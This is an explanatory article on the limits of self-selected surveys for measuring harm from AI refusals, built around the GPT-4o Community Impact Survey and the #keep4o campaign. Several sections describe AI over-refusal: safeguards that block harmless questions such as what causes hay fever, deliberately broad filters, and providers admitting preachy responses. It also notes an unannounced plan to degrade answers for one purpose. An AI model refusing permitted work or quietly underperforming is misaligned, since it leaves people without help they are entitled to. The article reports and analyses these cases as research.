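# What self-selected user surveys can and cannot reveal about harms from AI refusals

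## Refusals, over-refusal and the questions a survey is asked to answer

Developers train chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to decline some requests, including requests for help with building a weapon, and often add separate software that screens inputs and outputs. A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines all or part of a request. Refusals exist to prevent harm, but they also affect people who intend none. Some of those people say refusals have harmed them, and a few have gathered evidence of their own. In December 2025, two ChatGPT users released the *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025), which had 645 usable responses, and addressed it to OpenAI and to the justice departments of California and Delaware. "Refusal" covers several different experiences, so what such a survey can prove depends partly on which of them its respondents had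 in mind.

### The forms a refusal takes

A flat refusal gives the user little more than a sentence such as "I can't help with that." Several kinds of response fall between this and a full answer, and *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them for an experiment on how people react to refusals. A model may decline and give its reasons, or decline and offer something related but safer. It may also comply in part, with a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and contains no sentence that marks it as a refusal.

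OpenAI moved towards partial answers in August 2025 with GPT-5. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who wants the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge. The person might be preparing a fireworks display or a bomb. An older model, o3, treated the request as harmless and supplied the figures. GPT-5 withheld them, explained why, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' datasheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

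Whether GPT-5's fireworks reply was a refusal depends on the definition. Zheng and colleagues counted anything short of full compliance as a type of refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a technical paper on refusal behaviour, uses an automated judge to grade whether a response fulfils none of the request, offers a substitute, or fulfils part or all of it. The fireworks reply would probably be graded as a substitute. Survey respondents asked "Has the chatbot refused you?" have neither rule, so each has to decide what counts as a refusal.

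Respondents can also miss a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusal wording, has a class for implicit non-compliance, which includes replies with no explicit refusal, where the reader must infer it. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a woman who used chatbots for emotional support said she preferred hard refusals because "they're easy to identify", whereas soft ones seemed camouflaged to her.

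With routing, the service instead transfers a request, or the whole chat, to another model, usually a more restricted or less capable one. OpenAI began testing such a system in ChatGPT in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that sensitive or emotional topics might trigger a switch mid-chat, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The technology news site The Decoder reported that users who had chosen the older model GPT-4o complained of getting replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini".

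Anthropic calls its version a fallback. Its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs behind classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag requests in a few risky fields. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when the classifiers flag a request in the company's apps, a less capable model from its Opus line answers instead, and a notice explains the switch. The conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, a flagged request pauses the chat. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

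The default is harsher for software developers, who reach the model through a programming interface. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that unless they have set up a fallback, they receive a refusal code and no substitute answer, sometimes after the model has already begun to reply. The same flag on the same question can therefore leave one person with a slightly weaker answer and cause another person's whole task to fail.

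At least one safeguard gave users no notice. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's original plan to make Fable 5 less useful for building rival frontier models while still letting it respond. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and soon replaced it with visible fallbacks. Before then, users might have noticed poor answers but could hardly have reported the reason in a survey.

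### Withdrawal of a model

A provider can also retire a model, and users then lose it for every purpose, harmless or not, without any safeguard having judged a request. The #Keep4o campaign, whose members answered Duchesne and Xu's survey, grew out of such a loss. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studies the campaign as a backlash against OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025.

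Surveys of these users tend to measure the effects of several changes together. Duchesne and Xu reported experiences "since August 7, 2025", a period that includes the temporary removal of GPT-4o, its return, the start of routing and complaints about stricter safety rules. Most respondents reported worse sleep, stress or wellbeing over that period, but we can't tell from their answers which change was responsible, and the remedy depends on the cause. A more precise safety filter would help someone whose harmless questions kept triggering the router, but not someone who missed a retired model.

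### Over-refusal, and by whose standard

Over-refusal is refusing a request that the provider's own policy would allow or that carries no serious risk. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* reported that Fable 5, soon after its launch, declined to say what causes hay fever. The refusal came from a safeguard meant to keep people from obtaining biological weapons, but explaining pollen allergy doesn't help anyone do that. The older Opus 4.8 usually answered such questions correctly.

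Anthropic did not dispute that these blocks were mistakes in the individual case. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with a filter that stopped almost all biology queries. Anthropic expected many false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) but chose this approach because misuse in this field could be catastrophic. It described a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier stops even though they are very likely benign, so a block can be wrong about the request and still be what the designers intended.

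The hay fever case gets the same verdict under everyone's standard, but a chemist's request for help designing a molecule for a new medicine does not. Anthropic classes such work as dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves good and bad ends, and continued to block it after an August 2026 update that unblocked many everyday health questions. The refusal is correct under Anthropic's policy, but given the chemist's purpose it is an over-refusal, and a damaging one. The chemist knows that purpose for certain, while the classifier can use only the request and the rest of the conversation. But the chemist has no special knowledge of how many other people send similar requests, or why.

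Providers' policies differ too. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to follow instructions except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer. A refusal outside those categories is an error under OpenAI's rule, regardless of how Anthropic would have handled the same request.

Outside judges use their own definitions of over-refusal, so appealing to one doesn't settle the matter. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) considers the task and ignores the sensitivity of the material, so a model that declines to translate a violent passage has over-refused. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-step severity scale whose top step, labelled "over-refusal", covers responses that block far more than the user asked for, scold, or end the conversation.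 A curt "I can't answer that" about hay fever would fall in the middle of that scale, as a standard refusal. Two studies can therefore report very different rates of over-refusal from identical transcripts. A survey respondent who ticks "unnecessary refusal" is applying yet another standard, most likely the chemist's.

### What users say refusals cost them

The harms that users claim range from trivial to grave. Users often mention lost time and money. Duchesne and Xu's respondents reported spending both on looking for alternatives, and Anthropic charges for some refusals even when they arrive before any output. Users also complain of failed tasks, including obstructed study or work and delayed or abandoned projects.

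Refusals can also cause emotional harm. Tang and colleagues interviewed one person who felt shame at being told that a topic was inappropriate, and another who became angry and sad, as if losing a friend. A third had told a chatbot that a single drink now tired him more than it did when he was young. It replied that it could not give medical advice, and he began to suspect that it was no longer on his side. Such experiences can easily lead people to censor themselves by avoiding personal subjects or rewording them to avoid the filter. This may continue after the refusals stop, and a provider's records will contain little evidence of it because questions that people decide not to ask are never logged.

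Some users report losing support when they needed it, and others leave the service. Zheng and colleagues list abandonment, frustration and lower trust among the results of a gap between what users expect and what models do. If users who leave move to a tool with weaker safeguards, the refusal has shifted a risk elsewhere and may have increased it. Of the claimed harms, this would be the strongest safety argument against refusals. Establishing it requires evidence of where people went and what they did there, which a stated reason for leaving does not provide.

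### Five questions

A claim that refusals harm users can mean at least five things.

| Question | What it asks | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the harm happen at all? | One well-documented case |
| Prevalence | What share of the users concerned has experienced it? | A representative sample, or complete records joined to reports of harm |
| Severity | How bad is it for those it reaches? | Detailed accounts; measures of time, money or health |
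| Causation | Would it have happened without the refusal? | A comparison with similar people or tasks that met no refusal |
| Net effect | Does it outweigh the harm that refusals prevent? | Estimates of both harms |

A hypothetical case shows how much these differ. A chatbot with 100,000 weekly users has a safeguard against self-poisoning that blocks questions about medicine doses. Marta, who looks after her father, asks how many hours to leave between doses of his painkiller, and the chatbot declines to answer. She finds the printed leaflet forty minutes later and arrives late for work.

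If the transcript is genuine, it shows that at least one well-meaning user lost forty minutes because of a refusal. We still know nothing about the other 99,999 users. Suppose the company then checks its records and finds that the safeguard blocked 2,000 people that week, or 2% of users. The share who were harmed could be much smaller, because many may have had the leaflet on the table. The 2% also doesn't show how bad the typical case was, since it would be the same whether each person lost a minute or missed a dose.

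Survey respondents can misjudge what a refusal caused. Suppose Marta's bus did not run that morning. She still lost forty minutes because of the chatbot, but she would have been late for work anyway. If a survey asked whether a refusal had ever affected her job, she might well sincerely answer yes.

The net effect is harder still to establish. Even if all 2,000 people lost forty minutes solely because of the refusal, three of them may have been in crisis, asking how much would kill them, and never found out. Preventing three deaths would outweigh a great deal of lost time. But the safeguard may also have prevented nothing, since the same figures are printed on the leaflet. We cannot tell which is true from Marta's testimony or from 2,000 more accounts like it.

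Real safeguards involve the same trade-off. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity test cases in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more often. User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether such a trade-off is worthwhile. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred full compliance even when the researchers had assigned them a malicious motive. Users' judgments can also change with time. One man was furious when ChatGPT directed him to seek help, but later told Tang and colleagues that it "did the right thing".

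### Whom the answers stand for

The choice of respondents matters most when a survey is used to estimate prevalence. The target population is the whole group a conclusion is about, such as everyone who used ChatGPT in a given month, and the sample is the people who actually answered. When researchers draw a sample at random, heavy and light users, satisfied or not, all have a chance of being selected, so the sample tends to resemble the population. In a self-selected survey, people decide for themselves whether to take part, usually after seeing an open link. Those with a grievance have more reason to click, and those who never noticed a problem may not see the link at all.

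Tang and colleagues searched news reports and Reddit for examples of refusals in conversations about mental health. Nearly all the examples they found were bad experiences. They cautioned that people post about problems but often leave satisfactory exchanges unrecorded.

Duchesne and Xu posted their survey link under the #keep4o hashtag on X and in a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. They called their sample self-selected and warned readers not to generalise from it to average ChatGPT users. A campaign page, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, omits this warning and states that "94% of users report reduced trust in the platform". The survey's figure is for 421 current GPT-4o users who had followed the link and filled in the form.

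## The GPT-4o user survey and the campaign behind it

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). In that time, some people built work routines around it and others came to think of it as a friend. The dispute over its removal lasted another six months. Duchesne and Xu ran their survey in the middle of that dispute, which limits what their respondents could have been describing.

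### From the first removal to retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The model came back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports.

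OpenAI had safety reasons for preferring the newer model. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it later listed lower "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. Many protesters valued GPT-4o for qualities close to those OpenAI considered a risk.

On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Wu notes that the plan applied regardless of which model the user had selected. In the last week of September, subscribers noticed that other models were answering some of their GPT-4o chats, and the head of ChatGPT confirmed this on 27 September.

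A petition, *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*, appeared the same day and eventually collected at least 3,850 signatures. It asked OpenAI to let adults opt out of the new system, and said explicitly that it did not want safeguards removed. Another petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, complained that the system was overriding users who had manually selected GPT-4o. Subscribers could select GPT-4o again, but they could not be sure it would answer.

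Many of them also believed that OpenAI had promised to keep the model. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in a livestream on 29 October that the company had "no plans to sunset 4o". The release is partisan and accuses OpenAI of fraud, but it helps to explain why a December survey found so much distrust.

Duchesne and Xu opened their survey on 4 December 2025 and released the report on 18 December. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could still use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, and developers could still use it through the programming interface. But Wu reports that OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest"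 from that interface on 17 February, and that the newest version left there dated from November 2024.

The survey therefore opened four months after the first removal, about ten weeks after OpenAI confirmed routing, and eight weeks before the retirement date was known outside OpenAI. Respondents could describe the temporary loss of GPT-4o and their experience of the router, but could only guess what losing the model permanently would be like.

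### What the 0.1% counted

OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the retirement that GPT-5.2 now accounted for most usage and that just 0.1% of users were "still choosing GPT‑4o each day". News reports repeated the number widely, and it became the standard reply to the campaign. The number counts people who select the model on a given day, but OpenAI didn't say whether "users" meant everyone with an account, everyone active that day or week, or only people whose plan offered GPT-4o. It also didn't break the number down by plan.

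The choice of denominator matters because free users could not pick GPT-4o. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault*, a repost of a PCMag article, notes this directly after the 0.1% figure. The #keep4o movement called the figure "denominator inflation" and put ChatGPT's total user base at about 800 million, of which 0.1% would be 800,000 people. If, for illustration, one user in twenty paid for a plan, those 800,000 people would be 2% of the users who could choose GPT-4o.

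If OpenAI did include free users, the campaign is right that the figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could select it. That doesn't make it a "manufactured statistic", as the press release calls it, since 2% is also a small share. But OpenAI could have settled the matter by reporting GPT-4o use separately for free and paying users, as Altman had done for reasoning models in August 2025. According to his post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, daily use of those models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

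"Each day" is ambiguous too. The Decoder took it to mean the share who pick GPT-4o on any given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, described people who "still use GPT-4o everyday", which is a narrower group. On The Decoder's reading, up to seven times as many people could have used the model during a week as on a single day, if each of them used it on only one day.

The 0.1% figure also doesn't show why people had stopped choosing GPT-4o. Some will have preferred GPT-5.2, and others may have given up because the router kept replacing the model they had selected. Because the figure measures choice, it is not evidence for or against harm. It does put the survey's size in context. If 800,000 people a day were choosing GPT-4o, the 421 current users who answered Duchesne and Xu's survey were about one in 1,900 of them.

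### What the protesters wrote

Two studies of posts on X give some idea of the movement that the survey's respondents came from. Lai's study covers the first protest and appeared at CHI 2026, a leading conference on how people use computers. Lai used X's search service to collect all 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers each read every post and marked which of ten codes, such as treating the model as a companion, applied to it.

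Attachment to GPT-4o appeared in 402 posts, or 27%. People called the model a friend, gave it names such as Rui and Hugh, and wrote that they were grieving. What Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on the model as a tool, appeared in 192 posts, or 13%, and 93 posts showed both. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice a huge blow. More than half of the posts received none of the ten codes.

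Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, received the code for productivity and automated tasks, so the 13% doesn't show how many users depended on GPT-4o for their work. Most of the other posts in that group seem to have received the code "personal relevance", which the researchers gave to 143 posts and which covers feeling respected, remembered and understood. Dependence for work was a real complaint in August 2025, but a much rarer one than attachment.

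These figures are also shares of posts, not of users. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, more than half of which posted only once, while the ten most active wrote 28.1% of the total. Lai warns that the sample may not reflect users who experienced the change but posted nothing. The collection also ended weeks before OpenAI began routing conversations, so the study is evidence about the withdrawal of a model, not about refusals.

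A second study, by Wu, covers the later months, from August 2025 to March 2026. It gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 4,540 (7.9%) were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to the model's behaviour. About 10% demanded that OpenAI stop or undo such changes, and about 20% demanded that it restore GPT-4o or keep it available.

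Even after routing began, people in this movement asked for the model itself about twice as often as they asked for an end to interference with it. The survey's respondents came largely from the same hashtag, so many of them would have had a grievance about GPT-4o's removal in mind when they answered questions about the router.

Wu's percentages are rough. Each post got only one main theme, so a post that mentioned routing in passing would count under a different theme. So far Wu has tested only the coding of people's reasons for keeping GPT-4o, on 200 posts, with five language models and one human researcher. The coding of themes and demands has not been tested. The categories have also changed. A campaign page from May 2026, evidently based on the same set of posts, counts 4,951 that cited a trusted relationship as a reason to keep GPT-4o. The closest category in Wu's August paper has 8,403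 posts.

### How Duchesne and Xu ran the survey

Sophie Duchesne, a doctoral candidate in plant science at the University of Saskatchewan, conceived the survey and analysed the results, and S. Xu designed the questions. Both belong to the #keep4o community and use GPT-4o to help manage a disability or health condition. They disclose this at the start of the report and ask readers to check their work for bias. Unusually for a campaign survey, they also published the questions and the analysis code, and offered the raw data to academic researchers on request.

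Duchesne and Xu posted the link under #keep4o and in the Reddit forum r/chatgptcomplaints, inviting people to a "GPT-4o impacts survey" or a "GPT-4o accessibility impacts survey". The survey was open to current and former GPT-4o users and to GPT-5 users. Respondents were told that their answers would support "evidence-based advocacy, public education, policy discussions, legal analysis", so anyone who filled in the form knew that it was meant to help a cause. Duchesne and Xu did not tell them that the report would go to OpenAI and two state justice departments.

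The survey collected 659 responses, of which Duchesne and Xu kept 645. Three people got both questions about the models wrong, which suggested that they had never used the models. Fifteen, including one of those three, failed an attention check that asked for the answer beginning with the letter F. Duchesne and Xu kept three of the fifteen because they had answered in Japanese and the check made no sense in that language.

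This screening was sensible and removed about 2% of the responses. It protects against bots and careless clicking but not against a lopsided sample, because a sincere, attentive campaigner passes every check.

Of the 645 respondents, 421 currently used GPT-4o and 129 had used it but had since left ChatGPT. Most of the rest used GPT-5. Roughly two thirds of the current and former GPT-4o users reported a disability, illness or mental health condition, and those who did named almost three on average. A survey with "accessibility" in one of its two titles would attract such people, so the proportion can't be taken as typical of GPT-4o's users.

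### What respondents reported

Different questions went to different groups, so each percentage needs its own denominator.

| What respondents reported | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Model switching reduced their trust in the platform | 94% | 421 current GPT-4o users |
| They felt a need to censor themselves | 86% | 421 current GPT-4o users |
| They lost necessary support at a critical moment | 47.3% | 421 current GPT-4o users |
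| The same, among people with a condition | 55.1% | 256 current GPT-4o users |
| The same, among everyone else | 35.2% | 165 current GPT-4o users |
| Study, work or social tasks were obstructed after 7 August | 51% | 421 current GPT-4o users |
| Important projects were delayed or abandoned after 7 August | 48% | 421 current GPT-4o users |
| Routing was the main reason they left | 79.8% | 129 former users |
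| Routing contributed to their leaving | 17.1% | 129 former users |

The 94% represents about 396 people. In response to a separate question, 89.1% of the current GPT-4o users said that OpenAI's public communication had undermined their trust in the company, as did 83.8% of the 68 GPT-5 users who answered. The two groups used different models but were almost equally distrustful, which suggests that the survey reached people who already distrusted OpenAI, regardless of how the router had affected them.

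The 47.3% figure (199 people) is the most serious of the main results, and it is easy to misread. Duchesne and Xu present the answers under the heading of having avoided GPT-4o at a difficult moment because of concerns about routing. Some of the 199 may therefore have lost support because they stayed away from the chatbot, not because the router cut them off during a crisis.

That would still be a harm, but it would come from the user's expectation of being switched. OpenAI might reduce that expectation by explaining the router better, without changing how often it switches users. Another 32.5% said they had kept using the service with hesitation, 11.2% said they had found alternatives, and 9.0% said that nothing of the kind had happened to them.

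Among the 129 people who had left ChatGPT, 103 gave routing as their main reason, 22 called it a contributing factor and four said it had played no part. These people were still reading a hashtag or a complaints forum about ChatGPT in December. Someone who had cancelled in October to save money, or out of boredom, would probably never have seen the survey link. The result is therefore good evidence that routing drove some subscribers away, but poor evidence of what share of departing subscribers left for that reason.

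Former users also came closest to commenting on refusals in the ordinary sense, since most said that ChatGPT's guardrails, the limits on what it will discuss, had been too restrictive. All 47 who had used GPT-4o mainly for accessibility gave this as a reason for leaving, as did 89.7% of 78 others. The report doesn't separate declined requests from preachy answers or switches to another model, so "guardrails" could mean any of these.

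Respondents also rated their functioning and wellbeing from 1 to 10 for three periods: before they used GPT-4o, while they had stable access to it, and after 7 August. Current users with conditions reported a rise of 4.1 points from the first period to the second, then a drop of 4.1 points in the third. Those without conditions reported a rise of 3.0 and a drop of 3.8. These are very large changes on a ten-point scale. But respondents gave all the ratings in December, in the middle of the dispute, and had to recall how they had felt months or years earlier.

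The survey's most striking claim, based on these ratings, is that GPT-4o's benefit is comparable to that of antidepressants. Among 255 current users with conditions, those who said they relied more on the model also reported larger improvements in their lives. Differences in reliance accounted for 8.4% of the variation in improvement (a statistic known as R²). Duchesne and Xu compare this with clinical trials of antidepressants, whose results they convert to an R² of 2% to 3%.

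The two numbers measure different things. A trial randomly assigns people to the drug or the placebo, so the difference between the groups estimates the drug's effect. In the survey, each person supplied both ratings, and someone who was fond of GPT-4o would tend to rate both reliance and improvement highly. The 8.4% measures how closely those two opinions were related. It would be the same whether GPT-4o had helped everyone a little or people whose lives were improving for other reasons had credited the model.

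Finally, the survey asked current users what would happen if they lost GPT-4o permanently. Among those with conditions, 64% expected severe or catastrophic harm, compared with 49% of those without. About 90% of the current users with conditions who answered had already tried to replace GPT-4o for their accessibility needs, and 94.5% of those who tried said that no other model was adequate. They had formed that view after months of trying, so it deserves more weight than their predictions of harm. But they were all still using GPT-4o in December, and people who had found a good replacement were less likely to be among them.

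### The February follow-up

Duchesne and Xu emailed a second questionnaire on 2 February 2026, four days after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement. It went to people who had a condition and had said in the first survey that they used the model as an accessibility aid. Half of them replied before 6 February, giving 110 responses.

The survey invited only people who said GPT-4o had helped them. When 98% of the 110 respondents said they had felt empowered during the period of stable access, they were therefore largely confirming the answer that had qualified them for the survey. The 50% response rate is respectable for an emailed questionnaire, but it does not correct for this selection.

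Their answers about safeguards are more informative. Of the 110, 81% said the guardrails introduced since August had made them feel shamed or disempowered, and 79% said the guardrails had made their accessibility use harder or impossible. Only 3% said they had reached out to other people as a result, which Duchesne and Xu describe as the intended outcome. A similarly low figure among vulnerable users in general would count heavily against the router's design. But these 110 had found GPT-4o helpful and resented the interruption. OpenAI built the safeguard partly for people whose reliance on the model was harming them, and such people may not have recognised themselves in the survey invitation.

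The follow-up also asked what respondents' therapists or other specialists thought. Of the 75 people who answered about their use of GPT-4o, 47% reported a positive opinion and none reported concern. Of the 73 who answered about the router, 34% reported concern and 3% a positive opinion. The survey contacted no therapists, so these are patients' accounts of what professionals had said. Some patients might have left out a worried opinion, and others might not have discussed the chatbot in therapy at all.

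Both questionnaires closed before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. A third round with the same people a few months later could have compared their fears with what happened to them. The report's version history ends on 6 February, with the follow-up results still marked as preliminary.

### How the figures travelled

The report itself already omits some qualifiers. Its first finding is about "GPT-4o users sampled", but a later item in the same list is that 97% "of GPT-4o users who left ChatGPT" gave routing as a reason, with no mention of a sample. The warning against generalising comes near the end, under the limitations. The discussion also treats the gap between 55.1% and 35.2% as "strong evidence of disparate impact on disabled users" under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law against disability discrimination. The gap exists within the sample, but nobody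 knows whether disabled and non-disabled people with bad experiences were equally likely to answer, so the survey can't show whether the gap exists among all GPT-4o users.

In May, campaigners published the page that reported reduced trust among "94% of users" and sent it to OpenAI and to journalists (#Keep4o Community, 2026). To its credit, it gives the number of respondents on its first page. But it calls the survey an "academic" study, while the authors call it a community survey and say that they put speed ahead of peer review. It states that "90% of autistic users" find GPT-4o a "cognitive bridge", based on 78 people, and that 100% of users who tried GPT-5.2 found that it failed their accessibility needs, based on 80. It also presents second-hand opinions of therapists under the heading "Therapists Agree".

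The press release of 10 February changed the meaning of a result as well as its scope. It said the retirement "will disproportionately harm individuals with disabilities" and cited a regression coefficient of 0.27 and an R² of .217 as proof. Those statistics come from an analysis of 255 current users, which found that people who relied more on GPT-4o expected to suffer more from losing it. Because all 255 had a condition, the analysis couldn't compare them with users who had none, so it can't show that disabled people would suffer disproportionately.

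The survey did make that comparison elsewhere, with the 64% and 49% who expected severe or catastrophic harm, and the press release would have been better supported if it had used those numbers. But they are also expectations. People who dread losing a tool may cope better or worse than they expect, and the press release went out three days before anyone could find out. It also gives the number of respondents as 604, not 645, without explaining the difference.

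The #keep4o movement described Lai's study less accurately. Its press release said the study "establishes" a "neurological" form of bereavement and proves that the protest was mathematically predictable. Lai analysed the wording of posts and took no brain measurements. The release also said that people deprived of choice are twice as likely to join the resistance. Every post in the study carried the movement's hashtag, so the study can't show what makes a person join.

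Lai did find that posts complaining of lost choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 16 (51.6%) used rights language, compared with 14.9% of posts with little or no coercive wording. Lai describes this pattern as suggestive. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reported both the number of accounts, 381, and the small sample behind the 51.6%.

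The campaign also cited a growing archive of personal stories. The 4o Resonance Library's *How many people has GPT-4o transformed?* listed 722 testimonials at one stage. The press release put the total at more than 1,070, and the May page put it at more than 1,300. The archive's stated goals include demonstrating GPT-4o's benefits and advocating for continued access, so the rising total reflects the collectors' success in gathering stories at least as much as the number of people the model had helped.

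The argument has since been extended to a Google model. In *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the #Keep4o movement made a written submission to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The user also calls on Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that retiring such models pushes aside older, disabled and neurodivergent people. The post includes no data on who used Gemini 2.5 Pro or what they would lose.

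### Replies, a partial test and another questionnaire

OpenAI had not responded to the survey by May 2026, according to the #Keep4o Community, and no public reply from the justice departments of California or Delaware is known. OpenAI did address some of the underlying complaints in its retirement announcement, saying that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and that it was still working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". This admission is stronger evidence than the survey that over-refusal occurs, since OpenAI had no interest in inventing the problem, but it does not show how many people were affected.

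OpenAI had said that the improvements were "now in place", but 86% of the 110 people in the follow-up rated its claim to have acted on feedback as inaccurate.

At least one study has tested part of the movement's case without relying on its members. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. It tested GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and scored 2,100 responses against clinical criteria. The three models' empathy scores did not differ by more than chance could explain.

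This is evidence against the idea that every newer model must be colder, but it doesn't address much of the survey's finding about replacements. Respondents were comparing GPT-4o with the models they met in ChatGPT, including GPT-5.2, which the study did not test. They also often missed the familiarity they had built up over months of conversation. Scripted scenarios can't reproduce that, so a model that scores well for empathy can still feel unfamiliar to the person using it.

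Other users have tried to gather evidence on refusals more broadly. *User Experience Study*, a 16-page online questionnaire on the impact of "AI refusals, updates, and system changes", is open to any adult who has used a chatbot. In the introduction, the organisers promise to study experiences "without assuming positive or negative outcomes", a more neutral invitation than Duchesne and Xu's. The questionnaire also covers content filters, abrupt shifts in conversation and the removal of models, so the organisers will have to separate the answers on each topic if they want to identify the effects of refusals. Its public page gives no results.

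## How self-selection changes the numbers

Duchesne and Xu did not say how large the error from self-selection might be. They reported that 94% of current GPT-4o users lost trust in the platform, but the true share could be 50% or lower, even if every respondent answered honestly. A reader who subtracts ten points for bias may therefore still overestimate the share by a lot.

### The response ratio

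Call the true share of harmed users p. Suppose each unharmed user has a small chance r of answering the survey, and each harmed user is k times as likely to answer. The number k is the response ratio. Among N users, we would expect Npkr responses from harmed people and N(1 − p)r from unharmed people. Dividing the harmed responses by the total makes N and r cancel out:

share in the survey = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

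If k is 1, the survey share equals p. Otherwise, the odds in the survey (the number of harmed people for each unharmed one) are the true odds multiplied by k.

In the GPT-4o survey, 94% against 6% gives odds of about 15.7 to 1. If half of all GPT-4o users had lost trust, the true odds would be 1 to 1, so a k of 15.7 would produce the survey's result. When nearly everyone in both groups ignores a survey or never sees it, a small difference in response rates is enough to produce a k that large. Suppose GPT-4o had 800,000 users, which is the campaign's reading of OpenAI's 0.1% figure. Then 396 of the 400,000 who had lost trust answered, or about one in 1,000, and so did 25 of the 400,000 who hadn't, or one in 16,000.

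The same k would have a larger effect on the share of respondents who reported losing necessary support, turning a true rate of 5.4% into the reported 47.3%.

| Response ratio k | True share if the survey shows 94% | True share if the survey shows 47.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 47.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 23% |
| 5 | 76% | 15% |
| 15.7 | 50% | 5.4% |
| 50 | 24% | 1.8% |

Nobody knows k, so all of these figures are illustrations. The survey's data can't reveal it because they include only people who answered. Each question also has its own k. People who lost support in a crisis may have been much more eager to answer than people who only trusted OpenAI less, or they may have been too unwell to answer.

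### How recruitment through a protest raises the ratio

To end up in the survey, a person had to see the link, click on it, and finish the form. If harmed users are more likely than other users to complete each step, the ratios multiply. Suppose they were four times as likely to be reading #keep4o or the complaints forum, twice as likely to click once they saw the link, and twice as likely to finish. None of those ratios is remarkable, but together they give a k of 16.

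Recruiting through a protest community matters most at the first stage, because people with no complaint about the router had little reason to follow #keep4o and so never had the chance to answer. The survey's stated advocacy purpose probably raised the ratio again at the later stages. Campaign members are also likely to pass a link to others who share their grievance.

Some selection may have worked in the opposite direction. Users so badly affected that they gave up on ChatGPT, X and Reddit would have missed the survey link. For the most serious harms, k could therefore be smaller than the recruitment method suggests. If k fell below 1, the survey would understate the harm. This seems unlikely for reduced trust, since losing trust in OpenAI was close to being the reason people joined the protest.

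### Why a tiny correlation matters

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the error of any survey average, whether or not the sample was random:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the survey's average minus the true average, and f is the fraction of the population that answered. The standard deviation σ measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question, it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the population for whom the answer is yes, and it peaks at 0.5 when the population is evenly split. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between answering the survey and having the thing it asks about. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. In a random sample, it differs from zero only by chance.

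With 421 respondents out of an assumed 800,000 users, f is about 0.0005 and the square root is about 43.6. If the true share was 50%, the survey's error was 0.44, and dividing that by 43.6 and by 0.5 gives a correlation of about 0.02.

Here a correlation of 0.02 moves the result from 50% to 94% because the formula multiplies it by 43.6, though in most research a correlation that small would be negligible. It is also close to the largest possible value. Meng shows that the size of the sample limits ρ. When only one person in 1,900 answers and the population is evenly split, ρ can't exceed about 0.023, which it would reach only if every respondent had lost trust.

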